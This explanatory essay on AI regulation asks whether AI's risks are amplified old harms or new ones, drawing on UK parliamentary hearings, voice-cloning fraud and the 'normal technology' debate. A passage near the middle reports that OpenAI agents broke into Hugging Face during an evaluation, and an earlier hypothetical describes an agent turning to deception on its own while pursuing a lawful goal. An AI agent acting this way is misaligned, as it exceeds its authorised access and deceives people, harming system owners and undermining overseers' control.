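# Old risks made worse or new kinds of risk: the dispute behind AI regulation

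## The question of whether AI's risks are new

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that find patterns in data and use them to produce predictions, decisions, text, images or speech. Governments broadly agree that these systems can do harm but disagree about how to regulate them, and much of the disagreement is about whether the risks are new. Some ministers and lawyers think AI mainly worsens harms the law already deals with, such as fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, and that the authorities that handle those harms should deal with AI too. The UK has largely taken this approach. Others think advanced AI creates kinds of risk that the law has never handled and that need their own statute. The main example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, though much of it concerns old harms.

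An *amplified risk* is a harm the law already recognises that AI makes cheaper or faster to cause, more frequent or more severe. A *novel risk* is a harm that existing law does not recognise, or cannot attribute to anyone, because of what AI systems can do. Real cases are hard to sort this way because people use "new" to mean several different things.

An exchange in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the transcript of a UK parliamentary hearing on 25 February, shows the difficulty of deciding whether AI's risks are new. Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI, had said that existing duties and liabilities apply to AI just as they do to other statistical methods. Dame Chi Onwurah, an MP sitting in on the session, asked whether he regarded AI as one more statistical model. Narayan replied that AI was a significant advance in capability but at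 heart "an algorithmic method that is not novel". He said "Sure" when Onwurah responded that AI might not be radically new as a technology, "but its impacts are new".

They agreed, at least on the words. Narayan was talking about the technique and Onwurah about what happens when people use it, so both can be right. But their agreement settled nothing about the law. Onwurah then asked whether the government had analysed the gaps in existing regulation, and Narayan said he had not seen any such review covering AI as a whole. Neither of them said what "impacts" meant. An impact might be new because nobody has suffered that kind of harm before, or because far more people now suffer it.

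### Four senses of "new"

It helps to separate four ways a risk can be new. The names used here are working labels, not terms from any statute.

A risk has a *new outcome* when the harm has no counterpart in existing law. It has a *new cause* when a familiar harm comes about in an unfamiliar way, for instance through a decision that no person made or can explain. It has a *new scale* when a familiar harm affects more victims, causes bigger losses, or causes the same losses with far less effort. It has a *new position* when it arises at a different point in the supply chain from the one where existing rules apply. The supply chain is the sequence of organisations that build, adapt, sell and use an AI system.

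A risk that is new only in scale is amplified, and one with a new outcome is novel. A risk with a new cause or position can be either, depending on whether the law can still attribute the harm to somebody. For example, an employer might reject a job applicant on the advice of software that nobody in the firm understands. The cause is unfamiliar, but the employer still made the rejection, and Narayan's department had told the committee in writing that organisations deploying AI "remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". If that is right, the employer cannot use the unexplained algorithm as an excuse. The applicant may still struggle to prove anything, but that is a separate problem.

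*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026, describes AI's risks to human rights as "novel and serious". Its reasons are that AI systems are opaque, that people often do not know a system is affecting them, that harm can spread very widely and quickly, and that developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Opacity and concealment are matters of cause, speed and spread are matters of scale, and the shifting of liability is a matter of position. The rights on which the committee concentrates (equality, privacy, an effective remedy) all existed before AI. Its case for novelty therefore rests very little on new outcomes, so pointing out that discrimination is not new does not answer it.

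### A fraud with a cloned voice

Voice cloning is a good test case because all four labels are relevant to it. A speech model takes a recording of someone talking and generates new sentences in that person's voice. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a family whom criminals targeted this way. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026), published the same month, reports that fraudsters imitated a real sheriff.

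Lying to a frightened parent to get money is an old wrong, and fraud law covers it whatever tool the liar uses. Lawyers call such law *technology-neutral* because it defines a wrong by its conduct or its result. The daughter whose voice was copied is a victim too, but legal systems differ on whether the copying wrongs her, apart from the theft from her mother.

The change seems largest in scale, although the figures are weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report on 2025, and KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. That is about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of all losses, based on the totals of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion that the news site PPC Land quotes from the same FBI report. Cloned voices account for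 only part of the AI-related total. AARP, the American older people's organisation, notes that the FBI's category includes voice cloning in "family in distress" calls, but iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million to investment scams. If the categories do not overlap, roughly $261 million remains for every other kind of AI-related fraud.

The FBI has said the true numbers may be higher, which is plausible because a victim who believes a fake voice is real has no reason to mention AI. Since this is the FBI's first count, it also cannot show a rise. Blake (2026), in *Toronto Police Warn AI Scams Now Impersonate Banks and Telcos*, reported that about one in six of Toronto's roughly 17,000 fraud reports this year involved AI-assisted impersonation. The FBI's share is nearer one in 45. Different definitions probably explain more of this gap than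 anything particular to Toronto.

The better argument that the scale is new comes from how the calls are made. An impostor once had to be a good mimic, or to rely on a bad line and a panicking listener. With a cloning tool, an impostor needs only a recording and can use the same tool on the next family. The calls may also work more often, because a familiar voice lowers people's defences, according to a marketing professor Arshad interviewed. Narayan conceded the general point at the February hearing, telling the committee of a worry that offenders would automate faster than the authorities pursuing them.

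Whether the cause is new depends on how much the criminal leaves to the machine. If a person picks the target, writes the script and makes the call, AI has only given that person a better disguise. But the criminal could instead use an AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, to find families, call them and adjust its story during the conversation. In that case, no person chose the particular victim or the words. Fraud law would still have an obvious defendant in whoever gave the agent that aim. The defendant would be much less obvious if the person had given the agent a lawful goal and the agent had arrived at the deception itself.

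### From the developer to the person harmed

The remaining sense, position, depends on who built, supplied and used the tool. The *developer*, which the EU Act calls the provider, is the organisation that builds an AI model or system. The *deployer* uses it. The affected person may never have dealt with either.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why this path has become harder to follow. The developer of a task-specific system, such as one that scores loan applications, knows what the system will be used for and often designs it with the customer, so both can see what might go wrong. A *general-purpose model* can do many tasks, and other firms build it into products that its developer may know nothing about. Some firms between the developer and the customer now train the model further for a particular use, and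 others fit it into an application.

Suppose one company trains a speech model and another uses it in a dubbing app for people who make videos. A fraudster subscribes to the app, uploads a clip of the daughter and phones her mother. The speech company is the developer, the app company is the deployer, and the fraudster is a customer who has probably broken the terms of service. If the speech model is instead *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, the fraudster can run it at home without the app. The fraudster is then both deployer and user, and the only identifiable business involved is the developer, which has no control over the fraudster's copy.

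Existing law seldom holds the original maker of a technology liable for what others do with it. Courts usually limit liability to harms that a defendant could have foreseen, and as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody holds the inventors of the telephone liable for crimes that people plan over it. Under American product liability law, the supplier of a component is liable for an injury if the component is defective, if fitting it into the product makes it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in the fitting. This rule depends on a court being able to tell the component from the finished product. Once another firm has retrained a model and built it into something else, a court can no longer do that, and has to work out which change by which firm led to the harm. Wang and colleagues expect this to make cases longer and more expensive. But they do not think developers should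 escape responsibility, since there are few of them and they keep control over the systems they release.

The comparison with the telephone suits some voice tools better than others. The developer of a model that can write, translate, draw and speak might fairly say that it did not have kidnapping hoaxes in mind, but a company that sells a product for copying a particular person's voice from a short clip can easily foresee impersonation. The position of the risk is therefore new mainly for general models.

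### Which rules apply where

Under *sectoral regulation*, the existing authority for each field, such as medicines, finance or communications, applies the rules to AI as it does to everything else in that field. In the cloned-voice case, a financial regulator can ask whether the mother's bank should have stopped the payment, and a communications regulator can look at the telephone network. Each knows its own part of the case well, but the speech company is neither a bank nor a phone company and may have no regulator responsible for it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 UK regulators have some remit over AI and that none is dedicated to it.

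A *horizontal statute* is a single law that covers a technology or activity in every field of the economy. It can place duties directly on the speech company before anyone knows whether the model will be used in a dubbing app or a call centre. But general-purpose models share few features across their many uses beyond technical ones, such as the amount of computing power used in training, and Wang and colleagues argue that rules for the models themselves therefore tend to be broad but shallow.

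Rules also differ in timing. *Ex ante* rules impose duties that must be met before a product goes into use, and *ex post* rules apply after harm occurs, through liability or enforcement. Both sectoral and general regulation can use either kind. Medicines licensing is sectoral and ex ante, while fraud law is general and ex post. For AI, the UK relies mostly on ex post rules. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block them.

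For the mother, ex post law means that the police look for the caller and she tries to get her money back. An ex ante rule might require the app company to check that the person in an uploaded recording has agreed to the copy. That rule would not stop a fraudster who runs a model on his own computer. Any check there would have to be built into the model before its release, and a capable user might remove it. Wang and colleagues accept that ex post remedies may be inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible harm. For most victims, the theft is neither, so the argument for ex ante duties on voice tools has to rest on the number of calls and the difficulty of catching callers.

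### The two inferences

One side argues that existing regulators should handle AI because its harms are old, while the other sees new risks that require new law. The committee took the second view in its September report, asking for a dedicated AI Bill and a single regulator. The government has not committed itself. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026), who by then attended Cabinet as Minister for AI, wrote of "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which the campaign group posted on 1 December, complains that the government's formal reply to the committee, due on 14 November, had still not appeared.

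Both inferences leave out a step. Some law already forbids an old harm, but the authority responsible for enforcing it may lack the staff to keep up when the harm becomes cheap to commit, or the power to act against the firm best placed to prevent it. Fraud was a crime long before anyone could clone a voice, but the mother's bank or the police may still be unable to cope with voice-cloning fraud.

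A new cause or a new position is a reason to check the existing rules, which may already work or need only a small amendment. The government told the committee in February that some AI chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, the UK's law on harmful internet content, and that it was seeking powers to cover them. Bringing them in would extend an existing law and would not need a general AI statute.

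Narayan's evidence also includes a case that fits neither inference. Child sexual abuse material is a well-established crime, and ministers could have left it to the ordinary criminal law. Instead, Narayan told the committee that developers will face a distinct criminal liability over models that can create such material. The government decided that an old harm needed a new rule for developers.

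## The case that AI mainly intensifies existing harms

Most people who think AI mainly amplifies old harms believe existing law is enough, but they could accept the new criminal liability for developers whose models can create child sexual abuse material, because it deals with one identified harm. They object to a general AI statute. They argue that if the law defines a wrong by its result, it does not matter which tool the wrongdoer used. The result depends on where and how somebody uses the tool, so the authorities who know that setting should police it. A general statute would have to define AI instead, and nobody has found a good definition. Banks, hospitals and network operators are also responsible for the defences that stop most misuse, so a second layer of rules would cost money and leave people less sure who is responsible.

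People who make this argument have little else in common. Narayan is a minister in a Labour government, and the Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank in Washington. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, reaches a similar position in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). Farrar (2026) interviewed Alexander Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for research on the internet, in *Harvard Expert*. Pascal wants governments to regulate AI like any other technology, but also thinks they should not passively accept that AI is inevitable.

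The fullest account of the reasoning is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic new policies, and they expect it to change the economy over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not mean trivial. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that may come to overpower people.

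### The wrong and the tool

At the February hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, committee member Lord Murray used a real case to test Narayan's view that AI carries the same liability as any other statistical method. In 2024 it emerged that an algorithm the Department for Work and Pensions used to spot possible benefit fraud was producing discriminatory results. Narayan could not remember whether it was an AI model or only a linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line through data. In his view of the law, the department owed the same equality duty either way.

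The Productivity Commission prefers laws that apply whatever tool is used. It reasons that if a law bans only discrimination by employers through reckless use of AI, it won't cover an employer who discriminates with older software, and lawmakers will have to write another law when the next technology arrives. A general law against discrimination in hiring avoids both problems. A rule for AI alone may also push firms back to older tools that do just as much damage.

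American authorities have often applied existing rules to AI. The Cato Institute cites a notice in which FINRA, the body that supervises American stockbrokers, created no new duties for AI and referred firms to its existing rules. Courts have used ordinary professional standards to punish lawyers whose briefs cited cases that an AI system had invented. Cato also quotes Rohit Chopra, director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2023, as saying, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." His bureau and three other federal agencies made the same point in a joint statement that April. The statement is now mainly of historical interest. It made no law, and the statutes behind it apply regardless, but how vigorously agencies enforce them depends on who runs the agencies, and Chopra has since left.

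The difficulty with relying on existing law is proof. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, told the Productivity Commission that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that any existing law is extremely hard to apply to them, and it wanted an overarching AI statute to make the older laws work. The commission accepts that AI can make liability harder to establish, but doubts that one set of rules would help, because some high-risk uses raise no liability problem and others raise problems that rules on testing and record-keeping would not solve.

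That is a fair criticism of the proposal the commission was considering, a list of ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI. The criticism is less helpful to a claimant who cannot find out why a model rejected her. The commission also admits that tool-neutral law sometimes falls short. Australia requires imported car models to meet design rules because the government judged that neutral law would not deal well enough with defective vehicles. The commission leaves open whether some AI systems are like cars in this respect, but wants the case for special rules made separately for each use.

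### Where the risk appears

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as a new kind of model, from the applications firms build with them and from the adoption of those applications. They think both benefits and risks arise mainly when organisations use AI, so regulators are right to concentrate on use.

Their best example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the health software company Epic. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The old records contained that information, but when a prediction would have been useful on the ward, nobody had prescribed anything yet. Hospital staff or a medical regulator could notice a fault like this fairly quickly,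 but an inspector who examined the model without knowing how wards work probably would not.

Authorities in each field can also act on what they find. After the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices to which automated trading is thought to have contributed, new curbs on trading included circuit breakers, which halt the market when prices move too far. In self-driving cars, Narayanan and Kapoor credit a light touch from several regulators, each of which could revoke a licence. They think a revoked licence is a large part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, its more cautious rival.

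Lawyers were making a version of this argument before today's AI existed. In *No new acronyms required*, Clearwater, a partner at the law firm Dentons, traces it to the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who warned against inventing a separate body of law for each new technology. Clearwater expects accountability to fall on deployers, since they decide where a model operates and can see bias appear in a particular workflow.

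Narayanan and Kapoor themselves raise social media, which is an awkward case for their argument. Social media companies use recommendation algorithms, a kind of AI, to choose what each user sees, and competition has pushed them to use these algorithms more heavily. Regulators were slow to act. People can usually trace the harm from a self-driving car crash to the product, but researchers still disagree about what social media has done to its users. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to be more like social media than like cars, so they ask governments to collect evidence early. Sector experts know the context, but they may not be able to show what caused the harm.

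The events of July 2026 are harder to fit into this case. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, lists the incident among the causes of that September's alarm about AI, but thinks that talk of rogue synthetic minds misdirects public concern and distorts the law. Sinha has a point, since a company chose to run the evaluation and breaking into computers was already illegal. But sectoral regulation relies on someone who knows the setting, and no sector regulator is responsible for a developer's internal tests.

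### Drawing a line around AI

A statute on AI has to define AI. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derived six requirements for a legal definition from EU and American legal principles and from good legislative practice. The definition should not cover things that need no regulation or omit things that do, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to accommodate technical change.

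Schuett then tested the definitions that computer scientists, lawyers and governments had proposed, and they failed the first three requirements. A statute that defined AI as a machine that achieves goals in the world would cover a game-playing program that needs no regulation. It might also omit a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goal. Definitions that compare machines with human intelligence are no better, because experts dispute what intelligence is. Schuett found it debatable whether the definitions were understandable and practicable, and judged that they clearly met only the flexibility requirement.

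The first draft of the EU AI Act defined AI very broadly. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (Glauner, 2021) repeats evidence that Glauner, a German professor of AI, gave to members of the German and French parliaments. The Act's draft listed "statistical approaches" among AI techniques, so a program that calculates an average would have counted as AI. EU legislators dropped that list before adopting the Act.

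A narrower definition has the opposite problem. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, in areas such as criminal risk, insurance and child maltreatment. Most of these systems rely on the decades-old technique of regression on a small number of hand-picked variables. A law that exempts simple statistics would miss many of the systems that matter most to the people they are used to assess, but one that includes them would also cover a great deal of ordinary office software. The benefit-fraud algorithm whose type Narayan could not recall is a borderline case.

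Narayanan and Kapoor argue that listing dangerous fields instead of techniques does not help much either. They think risk may vary far more between tasks within a field than between fields. An insurer, for example, can use AI to decide a claim or to read a scanned form. The Productivity Commission had a similar complaint about Australia's proposed guardrails, which would have treated every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk. That could have included ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT.

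Schuett still advises governments to regulate, but to drop the word "AI" and target whatever causes the risk. That might be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as acting on the physical environment. The British liability for models that can create child abuse material already works this way, because it depends on what a model can do.

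The difficulty of defining AI is therefore a much weaker objection to a statute that names its targets than to one that applies to "AI" as such. Supporters of sectoral regulation can reply that a rule on facial recognition regulates a use, as they wanted, but they can't say this of a rule that depends on a model's capabilities. Of the five arguments, the one about definition seems to me the easiest for a careful drafter to address.

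### Defences around the model

Even a well-drafted rule for developers may target the wrong point for preventing misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get into a company's systems. The attacker might use AI to scan social media for personal details, pick out an employee, write a tailored message and then exploit the stolen password. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketing department from a thief, so training models to refuse harmful requests will block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think this limit is inherent.

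The defences that work are email filters, browser warnings, operating-system security and staff training, all of which companies built to stop human attackers. Against a cloned voice, the equivalent would be a bank delaying an unusual payment. A paper on AI security policy published by Educated Guesswork describes guardrails as modestly effective when a company hosts the model, but notes that a sophisticated user can turn to an open model that has none.

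The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of this outlook but not the safety half. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) argues that AI is abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. On this view, a government may be justified in stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. This is a serious objection to relying on banks and hospitals, which cannot easily prepare for an ability that nobody has foreseen.

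Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it

- restricts an activity because of harms that people expect but have not yet seen;
- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as toolmakers;
- bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

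The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they demand. They do not rule such measures out, but they doubt that limiting model releases would achieve much. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction brings only a few months' delay, and a government that wanted a longer one would have to control research and publication ever more tightly.

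They would rather spend on *resilience*, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. That means paying experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids as well as in technology products, and screening orders for synthetic biological material. They point out that software able to find security flaws at a scale no human could match has been freely available for years and became a core tool for defenders.

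Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the main advocates of relying on existing institutions, concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended and face real risk, and that limits on access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Their case also depends on how well existing institutions work. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they say the American federal government is bad at this.

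Catastrophic misalignment is disaster caused by an advanced AI system that acts against its developer's or user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative because further research might show that the true risk is zero. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind the "AI 2027" forecast), objects to labelling risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that stronger defences in banks, networks and laboratories protect against misaligned systems as well as criminals.

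That answer has partly persuaded at least one opponent. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the other side's policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI is not normal, since defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up. If so, the case for downstream defences does not depend on whether the risks are old or new.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also shifted their emphasis. In 2025 they wrote that keeping control of AI required no drastic intervention. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that adapting to advanced AI will need "dramatic institutional change". They still expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities, but their work no longer supports the idea that institutions will cope as they are.

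### The cost of a second layer

The Productivity Commission bases its warning about cost mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A 2018 survey put the average cost of adjusting to it above $3 million for firms with at least 5,000 employees. Other studies the commission cites found that European firms cut data storage by 26 per cent relative to American firms, venture investment in technology fell by 24 per cent, and the number of new apps halved.

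These effects are large but an unreliable guide to what an AI statute would do. The commission notes that most of the evidence is short-term and that firms may have adapted since. It adds that the law also affected many American firms, so comparisons with the United States may understate the damage. The figures also exclude the value of the privacy that people gained, and the law may have been meant to cause some of the fall in data storage.

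A more direct worry is that new AI rules would duplicate existing ones. The Australian guardrails would have required firms to test systems, manage risks and keep records, and the commission points out that medical device makers already do much of this. The commission also objects that such rules govern a firm's processes and do not directly prevent harm. Glauner feared that the EU draft would lead to disputes over which authority was responsible, and to contradictory or duplicate requirements in fields such as automated lending.

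Businesses told the commission that uncertainty was already holding back investment, though they drew different conclusions from this. The healthcare company Montu feared overreach, but also said that unclear liability made firms hesitate and that a lack of clear rules carries risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that clear rules can help a technology spread, using drones as an example. American aviation rules set out clear requirements in 2016, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor call the trade-off between regulation and the spread of technology false.

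The commission replies that new, untested rules also create uncertainty until courts interpret them. Australia has no settled international model to copy. By the commission's count in December 2025, places that produce 49 per cent of the output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had passed no AI-specific law. Places with a broad AI law produced about 35 per cent.

The Human Technology Institute, a research centre in Sydney, suggested a compromise in which existing law would be reviewed quickly while the guardrails were being developed. HTI (2025) wanted a proactive response so that individuals benefit from AI and the law deals adequately with its harms. The commission insisted on finishing the reviews first, because nobody could know how the guardrails would fit with laws that had not yet been checked. Finishing the reviews first makes sense for drafting, but it protects the public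 only if the authorities carry them out.

### Filling gaps one harm at a time

The commission therefore recommends AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, for uses of AI where existing frameworks cannot adapt sufficiently and technology-neutral rules are not feasible or would not reduce the risk enough. It applies this test to economy-wide laws such as the EU AI Act. It advises each authority to ask first what people use AI for in its field, how much risk AI adds to what would exist anyway, and whether better guidance, enforcement or amendments to existing rules would deal with that risk. The commission sorts the gaps such a review might find into four kinds.

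| Gap | Example | What the commission would try |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates a harm or makes a rare one common | Sexual deepfakes | A technology-neutral law, then an AI-specific one if that fails |
| The law covers the harm but may not apply to AI | Who counts as the "manufacturer" of a product | A clearer definition |
| The law applies, but AI makes the harm much more likely | Fraud | Better enforcement or heavier penalties, then a technology-specific law |
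| AI makes it hard to say who is liable | A system whose workings nobody can trace | A solution for each area of law, after a review |

The commission treats Australia's response to deepfakes as a model. Faking a sexual image of a real person was difficult and expensive until AI made it cheap. In 2024 parliament made it a crime to distribute sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake and whatever software produced them. The medicines regulator also reviewed its own legislation and found it largely appropriate for AI, but thought several definitions, including "manufacturer", might need amendment.

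The British government takes a similar but less systematic approach. Besides seeking power over chatbots that fall outside the Online Safety Act, ministers made self-harm and suicide content a priority offence under that Act. Platforms must now look for such material rather than only respond to it.

Others who see continuity with older technology want much more regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, calls generative AI the next step after search engines and social media, and concludes that governments should regulate it early rather than leave it alone for decades, as they did its predecessors. Abiri prefers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to the AI Act for this purpose, because AI companies increasingly shape what the public reads and believes. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory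 incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell adds that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

The Cato Institute, by contrast, warns that agencies may apply old rules to AI too zealously. It suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products with some rules suspended, to find out which rules to scrap.

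A government that legislates harm by harm has to notice each harm first. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that ministers find gaps by talking to the public and campaign groups and through regulators' routine reviews, but he could speak only for his own department. The government learned of the discrimination in the benefits algorithm because outside organisations challenged it. The Productivity Commission's reviews would be more thorough, since they would cover most of civil and criminal law and consider likely near-future uses of AI. That should be enough to catch the next harm like deepfakes, but it is much less likely to catch a capability that developers have not yet discovered in their own models.

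## How the UK relies on existing regulators

British ministers once planned a central team to look out for surprises of this kind. The plan appeared in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal statement of policy) that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published in March 2023. Labour took office in July 2024 but has kept the white paper's basic idea, that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields.

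### Five principles and no new regulator

Under the white paper's five principles, AI systems should be safe and secure, suitably transparent, and fair. Somebody should be accountable for them, and people should be able to contest harmful decisions and seek redress. The principles are not law, and the government left each regulator to decide what they mean in its field and apply them with its existing powers. Ministers said the arrangement would create no new rights or routes to redress for the time being, so it did not help people who had nowhere to complain.

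The white paper gives the example of a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, which uses AI to shortlist job applicants and may discriminate against groups that employers have rarely hired. Three existing regulators, rather than an AI inspector, would write joint guidance: the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office (which enforces data protection law) and the inspectorate for employment agencies. It might cover how to detect bias, what information to give people and what checks to make on suppliers. The company would follow the guidance, and equality and data protection law would apply to it as before.

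Ministers chose to regulate uses of AI because the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery carries little risk even in critical infrastructure, and a clothes shop's chatbot needs less scrutiny than a similar one that helps diagnose patients. Regulators also wanted risk assessments to count the benefits people lose when AI isn't used. Ministers rejected a dedicated AI regulator because they thought it would cause confusion and probably conflict with existing expert bodies.

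### Adaptivity and autonomy

This approach resembles the case for treating AI like any other tool, but ministers defined AI by two features that they thought called for a special response. *Adaptivity* means that a system learns from data, often by finding patterns people cannot see, and may develop abilities its programmers did not foresee. This makes its results hard to explain. *Autonomy* means that some systems make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible.

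Both features are new causes of harm, and the white paper calls the resulting risks "novel". Ministers therefore accepted that some of AI's risks were new, but thought existing regulators could handle the new causes if they shared a set of principles. Narayan's later remark that AI carries the same liability as linear regression is compatible with this view, because the same duty can apply to both but be much harder to enforce for AI.

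The definition also let ministers avoid the drafting problem Schuett had described. They were not making blanket rules for particular technologies, so they did not need a precise legal definition of AI, and each regulator could work out one for its own field.

The UK government admitted that some risks would fall between regulators, and gave self-driving cars as an example. Britain keeps its roads safe partly by licensing human drivers, which is little use when software does the driving, and regulators could not solve that problem alone.

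Ministers had two remedies in mind. The first was for officials in central government to keep a register of AI risks across the whole economy, watch for new ones, find out where regulators lacked powers or skills, and monitor whether the system worked. The second was to widen a regulator's remit or ask Parliament for a new law if officials found a gap.

The other remedy was a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the five principles. A regulator would have to show that it had considered each principle but could still decide that its field needed no action. Some regulators had told the government they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles. Ministers expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, when Parliament had time, but said they would drop the idea if the central team's monitoring showed that the system worked without it.

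### The plans and the missing review

In February 2024 UK ministers reported progress in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's response to a public consultation on the white paper. They had recruited a team to monitor risks across sectors, and promised to consult on the risk register that year, set up a steering committee of officials and regulators by the spring, and review gaps in regulators' powers. They also offered regulators some money for AI skills. They kept the principles voluntary because they thought the system still needed room to change, and put off a decision on the duty.

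The government also wrote to 13 regulators and to the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of a government department. The recipients ranged from the Bank of England to Ofsted, the schools inspectorate. The government asked each to publish a plan by 30 April 2024 explaining what AI risks it saw in its field, what it was doing about them, whether it had the right skills, and what it would do over the next year. They published the plans that spring.

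Asking regulators for plans was a sensible way to make them think about AI, but a poor way to find gaps, because fourteen regulators each describing their own field would not reveal what none of them covered. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, had already found in July 2023 that large parts of the economy were unregulated or only partly regulated, Computer Weekly reported. Nobody comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment, although recruitment was one of the white paper's examples. The institute also listed central government departments among the gaps, which would include the Department for Work and Pensions and its benefit-fraud algorithm.

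In 2023 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for an analysis of gaps in regulators' capacities and powers before ministers attempted any legislation, Computer Weekly reported. After the government's February 2024 response, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, said he was pleased that the analysis "will now take place", in a comment that Wired-GOV published. Later that year the committee still thought the government's central co-ordination needed much more development, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. It wanted the gap analysis to propose joint investigations and quicker ways for one regulator to pass a case to another.

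The general election followed in July. Two years after Clark's comment, Narayan told Onwurah at a hearing that he had not seen a single review of gaps across AI. He also told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he hoped the privacy and equality regulators would consider AI in their ordinary work. Onwurah then asked who was responsible for ethical standards in the government's own use of AI. Narayan said each department was responsible, with shared standards from the Government Digital Service, but he did not know whether that body could enforce them.

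Despite Narayan's answer, some officials may have done part of the review without telling him. But a review that the minister for AI has not seen cannot be guiding AI policy. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body co-ordinated AI regulation.

### The most capable models

In its 2024 response, the UK government made stronger claims about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It wrote that more powerful AI poses "new and amplified risks". One of its examples was that a criminal might use a drug-discovery model to design harmful compounds. According to Mondaq's *UK government response to AI regulation consultation*, general-purpose models are difficult for the British system because they have so many uses that no single regulator is clearly responsible for them. Serious risks might therefore go unaddressed.

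Ministers therefore made a case for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop such models, while sector regulators continued to make rules for their use. They predicted that every country would eventually need legislation, but would not act yet because they feared that early rules would go out of date and hold back useful products. According to Computer Weekly, they thought countries would want binding measures if capabilities continued to grow exponentially and voluntary measures proved "incommensurate to the risk". The white paper had made no exception for these developers, but within a year of publishing it, the Conservative government had accepted in principle that sector regulators could not regulate AI on their own.

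Labour took up the idea and promised a bill. According to the campaign group ControlAI, Peter Kyle said as technology secretary that Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the bill would do this and make the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, an arm's-length organisation.

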